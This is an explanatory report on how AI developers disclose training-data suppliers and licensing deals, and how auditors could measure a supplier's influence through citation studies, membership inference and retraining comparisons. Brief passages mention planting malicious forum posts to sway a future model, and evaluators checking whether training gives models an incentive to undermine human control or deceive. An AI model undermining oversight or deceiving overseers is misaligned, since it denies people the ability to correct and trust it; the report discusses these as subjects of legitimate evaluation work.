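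The overall grades are a poor guide to how much a summary reveals about suppliers. In AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the section on private data scored 35 per cent for transparency, the lowest of any section, but 100 per cent for usefulness, even though it names no supplier. A developer can score well on part of this scale because the form requires so little information about private data.

### What a reader could learn about News Corp's deal

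OpenAI's contract with News Corp is the largest known deal with a publisher, so it is a good test of what the disclosures reveal. The table compares OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra with what a complete form would have to contain.

| Question | OpenAI's summary | Fully completed form |
|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI license data from rightsholders? | It has partnerships that "may include" archives | Yes or no |
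| Is News Corp one of the suppliers? | No answer | Not required |
| Did the model train on the Wall Street Journal's archive? | No answer | Not required |
| Did OpenAI's crawler copy the Journal's website? | No answer | Yes, if the site was in the top 10% |
| How much News Corp text did the model see, and when? | No answer | Not required |
| Were the opinion pages included? | No answer | Not required |
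| Does ChatGPT fetch News Corp's articles? | Partnerships "may include" display | Voluntary |

OpenAI could have answered two of these questions more clearly, but the EU does not require companies to answer most of them. Readers can learn more from News Corp's own announcement, which at least named the buyer and the newspapers covered. The price came from press reports.

If OpenAI trained on News Corp's archive, California's law, applied literally, would require it to name News Corp as the source or owner of that dataset. Readers would then know that the deal affected the training data, but not how much weight the archive had.

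The summary also makes it hard to link a deal to a particular version of a model. OpenAI applies it to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A developer that trains a model further has to update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference. If OpenAI added articles from Le Figaro, which became a partner in November 2026, to a later version, the update might come months after the release and still not mention the newspaper.

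### How much more could companies reveal?

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on more specific questions than the EU asks. In the December 2025 edition, Google scored zero on the question of how it acquires data. It had answered that it used "most of these industry methods" and described the kinds of data in its training sets (Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*).

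The index also scores companies on whether they disclose the five largest sources of data from their own products. xAI scored zero on this question, and its entry quotes a passage about the personal information that users may provide (Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*). Disclosing these sources might have shown how heavily Grok relies on posts from X, which a list of licensing deals cannot show.

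Developers of open models show that much fuller disclosure is possible. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for Olmo 3 and the proportions used at each stage, so outsiders know how much of its mid-training mix came from Reddit, and Ceron and colleagues could measure the political leaning of its data. AIAL gave Apertus, the Swiss open model, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and gave two small models from the French company Pleias the top grade for both.

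Commercial developers can fairly object that these projects have fewer secrets. Maynard notes that the makers of Apertus and two other open models reported no commercial licences, so they had no confidential contracts to protect. But developers that license data can still publish a useful summary. Bria trained its image model Bria 3.2 entirely on commercially licensed pictures, and AIAL gave its summary a B+ and an A+. The Dutch project GPT-NL named its news suppliers and stated how many tokens they provided.

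### Trade secrets, prices and lawsuits

AI companies' main argument for secrecy is that their choice of data gives them an advantage over competitors. xAI told a court in California that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A developer may have spent millions of dollars finding out which sources improve a model, and a rival could save that money by copying a published list of them.

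This is a better reason to hide how a company uses its data than to hide who supplied it. Many partners have already announced their deals, and a rival that knows OpenAI licenses the Wall Street Journal still doesn't know how much of it to use or when. CAIDP adds that much of what xAI wants to protect is other people's copyrighted work and personal data. A selection of other people's work can itself be valuable, so this doesn't fully answer xAI, but it weakens the claim that xAI owes the public no information about its sources.

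The conflict is harder to avoid when disclosing how much data was used and when. Researchers need to know a supplier's share of each training stage to estimate its influence, but competitors would most like to know this too. The Commission sided with the developers and does not require them to disclose the exact mix. As a compromise, developers could report broad ranges, such as whether a supplier provided less than 0.1 per cent of any training stage, between 0.1 and 1 per cent, or more. This would distinguish an archive mixed into a much larger web crawl from one that a developer had saved for mid-training, without revealing the full mix.

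Keeping prices secret also affects bargaining. A buyer that pays one newspaper $50 million a year has good reason to hide that figure from the next. Simon accepts that companies have the right to keep terms private, but argues that this hurts smaller publishers, which cannot afford consultants to work out whether an offer is fair. AI start-ups have the same problem and may overpay or decide to scrape the text instead. Researchers do not need the price to study a supplier's influence on a model, so a rule could keep prices confidential and still require companies to name their suppliers.

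Disclosure could also create a security risk. If a developer revealed that it gave extra weight to a certain forum, someone could plant false or malicious posts there to try to influence the next model. This risk is real for sites where anyone can write, but much smaller for a newspaper with editors or an archive from the 1990s. Developers could reduce it by reporting sources only after they finish collecting the data.

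Fear of lawsuits may be companies' strongest motive for secrecy, though they are less likely to mention it in public than their other reasons. One purpose of the EU summaries is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so an honest list of sources could give a publisher the evidence it needs to sue. Companies understandably want to avoid this, but that is a poor reason for legislators to let them stay silent. AIAL found that none of the data sources at issue in current AI lawsuits appeared in the summaries it examined.

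The EU could have required more disclosure. CSPLA (2024), a report for the French government's advisory council on copyright, argued that the Act did not rule out a list of the protected works used in training. The Commission took the narrower view that naming individual works would go beyond a "summary". Naming suppliers would require much less detail than listing every article, and the Commission can revise the form as it learns how well the form works.

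### Telling a regulator, or the reader

Companies could give a regulator the details they don't want competitors to see. The AI Office can already demand technical documentation and other compliance material from developers, and can fine those that give incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It could therefore ask for the names, quantities and training stages that the public form leaves out.

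Confidential disclosure to a regulator would protect trade secrets, but it would help the public only if the regulator asked the right questions. An official checking copyright compliance may have no reason to ask whether a model was trained on a newspaper's opinion pages four times. Outside researchers still could not test the supplier's influence unless the regulator gave them access or published its findings. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California's law, argues more broadly for public disclosure because large technology companies control what anyone can learn about systems that affect what people read, and users need that information to make their own choices.

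The British think tank IPPR has proposed standard labels for AI-generated news, similar to nutrition labels on food, that would show what kinds of sources went into an answer. Labels would suit retrieval well, because the system can record the pages it fetches. They could also cover pages that influenced an answer but weren't linked. If labels showed which sources had a contract with the chatbot's maker, readers could watch for favouritism themselves. Labels could not identify the training data behind an answer, because a model keeps no record of which documents shaped a particular sentence.

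## How could an auditor tell what a supplier's data did?

An auditor can show without the developer's help that a chatbot cited a newspaper more often after the developer signed a deal with the paper. To show that the newspaper's text changed the model's opinions, style or deference, someone has to train the model with and without that text, and only the developer can do that for a commercial model. Tests that need less access can suggest whether the text was in the training data, but not whether it changed the model's behaviour.

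### Before and after a deal

A newspaper that ChatGPT cites often may have been popular before it signed with OpenAI. An auditor can allow for this by measuring how its citations changed after the deal, then subtracting the change at a similar outlet that didn't sign. Suppose the partner rises from 10 to 14 per cent of answers, while the other outlet rises from 10 to 12 per cent. The estimated effect of the deal is

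(14 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 2 percentage points.

Economists call this design difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the deal, the partner would have gained the same 2 points as the other outlet.

All four percentages come from samples, and their errors add up. If each percentage is based on n independent queries, the standard error of the estimate is

√((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ n).

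With 1,000 queries for each percentage, the standard error is about 2 points, as large as the estimated effect. The true effect could plausibly be from −2 to 6 points, so the auditor can't tell whether there is one. With 8,000 queries for each percentage, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the plausible range narrows to between 0.6 and 3.4 points.

Even 8,000 queries may not be enough if the auditor collects them all on one day. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* that extra queries cannot average out events that affect a whole day's results, such as an update to the search system. They simulated studies that ignored such events and calculated for each a range meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The range did so in 76 per cent of studies with 25 queries, but in only 16 per cent of those with 1,600. All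 four researchers founded a company that sells such measurements, though their warnings also apply to its products.

The subtraction cancels out events that affect both outlets equally, but not one newspaper's big exclusive. The table assumes that each outlet's citation rate also varies independently by about 1 point from day to day.

| Queries per percentage | Days measured before and after | Standard error |
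|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Any number, no daily variation | 2.0 points |
| 8,000 | Any number, no daily variation | 0.7 points |
| 8,000 | One before, one after | 2.1 points |
| 8,000 | Ten before, ten after | 1.0 points |

An auditor should spread queries over many days and ask each question at least twice on the same day to see how much the answers vary by chance. When Mehri and colleagues repeated 100 queries on ChatGPT, two answers from the same occasion shared 30 per cent of their cited websites, and two from different days shared 28 per cent. Almost all the change that a once-a-day check would have found was therefore chance. Three attempts are too few to show that a chatbot always leaves out an outlet, because an outlet that appears in 60 per cent of answers will be missing from all three about 6 per cent of the time.

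The links in an answer are also a poor record of what the chatbot read. On ChatGPT's public site, only 5 of the 604 pages cited in answers were among the 1,481 pages listed as search results. Chen and Koudas, who used the API, found every cited page in ChatGPT's search results. Publishers' server logs could help because they record a chatbot's visits to a page, but they would not record articles that a partner sends through a direct feed.

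The auditor also has to know which outlets signed deals and when their data began to arrive. In another simulation, Mehri and colleagues gave some sources an artificial boost of up to 20 points. They never detected the effect when the analysis left out which sources had been boosted, but they detected the 20-point boost every time when it included that information. Some licensing deals are secret, so an outlet with no announced deal may still have one. A partner's feed may also start months after its deal is announced.

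### A test case from Google

A recent change to Google's rules made a real study of this kind possible. Until 2026, websites could stay out of AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic. By 31 August 2026, Google had given every site a setting that removes it from AI Overviews and, according to Google, doesn't affect its rank in ordinary search. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) examined whether sites used the setting.

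Liu, of Washington University in St. Louis, compared 22,000 sites that block AI crawlers with 180,000 that do not. For each of 129,000 search terms, the data included two results pages from before the change and one from after. Liu tracked each site on the same search term across these pages and adjusted for its rank in the ordinary results. If the blocking sites had left AI Overviews, their citation rate would have fallen relative to the others.

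The table shows the change for sites that block Google's AI training crawler, relative to sites that block no AI crawler.

| How Liu weighted the sites | Change in citation rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Limited weight for very large sites | +1.10 points | 0.33 |
| Equal weight for every result | −2.60 points | 0.91 |
| Equal weight, without the ten largest sites | +0.56 points | 0.46 |

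The fall in the second row comes from three very large sites (Amazon, PubMed Central and Reddit) and may not mean that sites were leaving. Amazon's citation rate dropped from 60 to 25 per cent in the first week, but the rates for eBay and Home Depot, which don't block Google's training crawler, fell as far. Reddit's rate fell from 51 to 43 per cent and was back at 52 per cent by November, while the rates for Quora and Medium fell at least as much as Reddit's. Google had probably changed how it chose sources at about the same time as it introduced the setting.

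An auditor of licensing deals could easily make the same mistake. If OpenAI started to favour forums in general in the month it signed a deal with one, comparing that forum with newspapers would attribute the whole increase to the deal. The auditor should therefore compare the partner with a site of the same kind, and check whether one or two very large sites produce the result.

Liu also compared the two results pages from before 31 August, when the worldwide setting could not yet have had an effect. Sites that blocked Google's crawler were already gaining on the others, by 0.60 points with a standard error of 0.36. After Liu allowed for a separate trend in each group, the later gain of 1.10 points shrank to 0.30, with a standard error of 0.59. An auditor of a licensing deal could similarly check whether the partner was already gaining on similar outlets before it signed.

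The study found almost no sign that sites had opted out. Only one site owner, a search consultancy called Zyppy, had publicly confirmed using the setting, which let Liu check the method. AI Overviews cited Zyppy on 6 of 10 relevant pages shortly before it opted out and on none of 7 while it was out. An auditor of licensing deals would benefit from a similar case, such as a publisher willing to confirm when its feed started and stopped.

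If the buyer's chatbot cited a partner more often after the deal, but rival chatbots did not and citations of similar outlets did not rise, the deal would be the most likely cause. OtterlyAI's data can't be used for this comparison because it covers only one month. Even with a clear rise, the auditor would not know whether the company had changed its ranking, gained access to more articles or trained the model to prefer the partner. To test whether the model prefers the name itself, the auditor could swap outlets' names on identical articles, as Khan and colleagues did.

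### Was the text in the training data?

An auditor who can see the probabilities a model assigns to tokens can test whether a particular text was in its training data. Researchers call this membership inference. Training on an article makes its words more probable, so if a model predicts an article unusually well, it may have trained on it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some texts, such as routine weather reports, are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them.

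*Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing tests often misclassify unseen text as training text. It proposes a method that adjusts the model's probabilities to separate the two more clearly. An auditor can also train reference models, some with the text and some without it, and see which group the audited model resembles, but this costs more.

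Even the compute-intensive approach makes many mistakes. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest tests to models with up to 1 billion weights. Given a random training text and a random unseen one, the test picked the training text less than 70 per cent of the time in practical settings, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

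Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 articles, of which 1,000 were in the training data. A test with about that accuracy might flag 45 per cent of the training articles and 20 per cent of the others. It would flag 450 articles correctly and 1,800 wrongly, so four out of five flagged articles would not have been in the training data.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from a single text gets weaker as models grow and train on more data with fewer repetitions. Newer tests therefore combine weak signals from a whole dataset. Suppose articles from a licensed archive score, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher than comparable unseen articles. An auditor couldn't detect this difference from one article. With 2,000 articles in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.03 standard deviations,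 so the difference would be detectable.

Such a test needs some text known to be in the training data, some known to be outside it, and a separate set for choosing the threshold, according to *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025). A publisher might supply unpublished drafts as the outside text. Articles published after training ended are less suitable, because the test could detect new names and events rather than whether the text was in the training data.

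If a company hides its model's probabilities, the auditor can still check whether the model completes distinctive phrases from the supplier's data, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media. If the model doesn't complete them, that proves little, because a model can train on an article without being able to recite it.

Even a perfect test could not show where the text came from. The model might have learned a Wall Street Journal article from News Corp's licensed files, a free copy or a Reddit post. The best articles to test are therefore ones that never appeared online. A publisher could also put distinctive wording only in the copy it sends to the buyer, though this wording would probably have to appear several times in the training data before a test could detect it.

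The presence of a text in the training data does not show that it influenced the model. A newspaper's articles might be among billions of documents that express the same views, or post-training might override their effect. Tests that detect whether a model was trained on a text are useful mainly for checking a company's claim that it did not train on a source.

### Estimating influence and tracing answers

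An auditor who has the model's weights and training data can estimate a document's influence without retraining the model. The auditor calculates how training on the document would adjust each weight, and how those adjustments would affect a chosen behaviour.

Suppose a model has just two weights, and an article raises the first by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.01. The auditor measures how favourably the model describes a politician. Raising the first weight by 1 would increase this score by 3 points, and raising the second by 1 would increase it by 1 point. The article's estimated influence is

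(0.02 × 3) + (−0.01 × 1) = 0.05 points.

Real models have billions of weights. More elaborate versions of the method also account for how the rest of training would respond. The auditor can add up the estimates for all of a supplier's articles to see which ones matter most.

The total is a rough guide to what would happen without the supplier. The method works best for small changes, and removing an entire archive may be a large one. It can also miss overlap between sources. If ten newspapers reported the same story, removing one might change nothing, but removing all ten could prevent the model from learning about it. An auditor should therefore check some of the estimates against actual training runs.

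An auditor can start with a model's answer and search the training data for the same wording. Anyone can do this with Olmo 3, whose training data is published, and the Allen Institute's tool OLMoTrace automates this kind of search. A long, unusual match is good evidence of where the model could have learned the wording, although several suppliers may have published the same sentence.

Tracing works much less well for opinions and manners. A model can favour a policy without repeating any sentence from the articles that led it to do so, and the search would not find those articles. Even a favourite word can be hard to trace, as "serendipity" was for Olmo 3.1.

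### Training with and without the supplier

The decisive test is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the supplier's data. Both should have the same design, training settings, number of training tokens and post-training. The auditor should replace any data removed with other text, as in the Norwegian comparison.

An auditor needs three versions of the model to measure both the effect of the supplier's text and the effect of the deal. The first is trained on everything. The second leaves out the supplier's licensed files but keeps any copies that crawlers found, and the third leaves out both. Comparing the first version with the second gives the deal's effect through training, and comparing it with the third gives the text's effect.

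The auditor can then give every version the same tests. They could test opinions with statements from voting advice websites, source preference with identical articles under different outlets' names, and deference with mistaken claims by users. They could compare style by counting words and punctuation. If they also compare which sources the versions cite, every version needs the same search system. The auditor should choose the main measures in advance, because 100 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about five false alarms even if the supplier's data had no effect.

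Two models trained on identical data also differ by chance, for instance because they started from different random weights. Suppose such models' scores on a political test vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the supplier's true effect is also 1 point. If the auditor trains n models with the supplier's data and n without, then

standard error = 1 point × √(2 ÷ n).

With one model of each kind, the standard error is 1.4 points, so chance could easily hide or reverse the effect. Using eight of each reduces the error to 0.5 points. Asking one pair more questions would not solve this, because it would only measure that pair more precisely.

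Sixteen training runs would be far too expensive with a commercial model but could be affordable with a small one. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 15,000 times as much computing as one with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Sixteen of the small runs would need about a thousandth of the computing of one large run.

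Tests on small models may be misleading, however. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, smaller models learned from a source only when it made up a larger share of the training text, so a small test model could show no effect even if the commercial model would. The auditor should keep the share and timing of the supplier's data the same, train models of several sizes and check whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. If the effect changes direction between sizes, the auditor can't use the small models to predict what happens in the large one.

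When a developer adds a supplier's text only in mid-training, the auditor can start from a saved copy of the large model and repeat just that stage. Repeating 100 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion takes less than a hundredth of the compute, and the auditor doesn't need a small stand-in model. But the auditor must keep the rest of the mid-training mix and repeat the post-training that followed. Training a finished model on the supplier's articles alone, as in the Llama 2 experiment with Chinese state media, could greatly exaggerate their effect.

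### Swapping data vendors

The same approach works for preference data. A developer could send the same prompts, candidate answers and instructions to two vendors, then train one copy of a model on each vendor's ratings. Both copies should start with the same reward model, because reward models carry values from their own pretraining.

Repeating the test without detailed instructions would show how much the customer's rules matter. The table gives invented figures for how often the trained model agrees with a user's mistaken claim.

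| Source of the ratings | Detailed rules | No detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor X | 20% | 26% |
| Vendor Y | 22% | 34% |

Here, switching vendors changes agreement by 8 points without detailed rules but only 2 points with them. The rules reduce agreement by 6 points for X and 12 for Y.

Each vendor should also deliver at least two batches from different groups of raters. If models trained on two batches from vendor X differ by 3 points, a 2-point difference between X and Y is little evidence that the vendors' data differ. This experiment is much cheaper than another pretraining run, so cost shouldn't stop a large developer from trying it.

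### What contracts and instructions would show

A behaviour can have several causes, and sometimes an auditor can tell them apart only by reading documents. If ChatGPT shows more of a partner's articles after a deal, the contract may reveal whether OpenAI promised prominent placement or only gained access to the articles. It would also settle questions that announcements leave open, such as which sections the deal covers and whether OpenAI may train on them. The contract would show a promise not to criticise the partner, even if that promise never affected the answers the auditor tested.

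An auditor can similarly use rater instructions to distinguish a company's policy from its raters' opinions. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a medicine, a behavioural test cannot show whether raters disliked the answers or followed a rule against them. The instructions would also reveal rules for rare situations that an auditor might never think to test.

A contract doesn't show how a developer actually used the data. A developer with permission to train on an archive might use only its recent articles, or none of it. The auditor also needs records of which files went into each training stage, how many times each was used and which batches of ratings the developer kept. Without them, an auditor might attribute a model's behaviour to data it was never trained on.

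OpenAI's public statements can't replace these records. For its o3 and o4-mini models, the company referred to "information that we partner with third parties to access", so Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave it a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. Regulators in some places can demand more, but the outside assessors who now work inside two AI companies may be best placed to look.

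### May the embedded assessors look?

The published terms for assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI do not expressly give them access to licensing contracts, suppliers' names or rater instructions. Some assessors may see training data, but their announced tasks concern dangerous or deceptive behaviour, not where the data came from.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, appears to have the widest access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees a level of access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information, such as training information, is too commercially sensitive to publish, and that outside evaluators get deep access to the company's information instead. METR might therefore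 be able to find out where some of the data came from, but the announcement doesn't mention suppliers.

Even if METR found out what a supplier's data did, it might not be able to tell the public. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls within them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers, which could easily include a list of data sources. METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it.

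OpenAI began a narrower programme in November with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that assessors receive what each evaluation needs, which can include "training and evaluation data". METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models.

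Apollo Research has the task closest to an audit of purchased data. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. OpenAI has promised Apollo "relevant training data" and records of changes to training. If human ratings or grading rules are relevant to that question, Apollo might see some of them, but it has no announced reason to ask which vendor supplied them or how a publisher's archive affected the model's politics.

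Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion even on its own questions (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors might therefore struggle to reach staff who buy data or write rater instructions. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

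Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as not comparable to an employee's, and the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. Transluce can request more access and will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. If Transluce asked who had supplied a model's preference data and OpenAI refused to say, the public would at least learn of the refusal.
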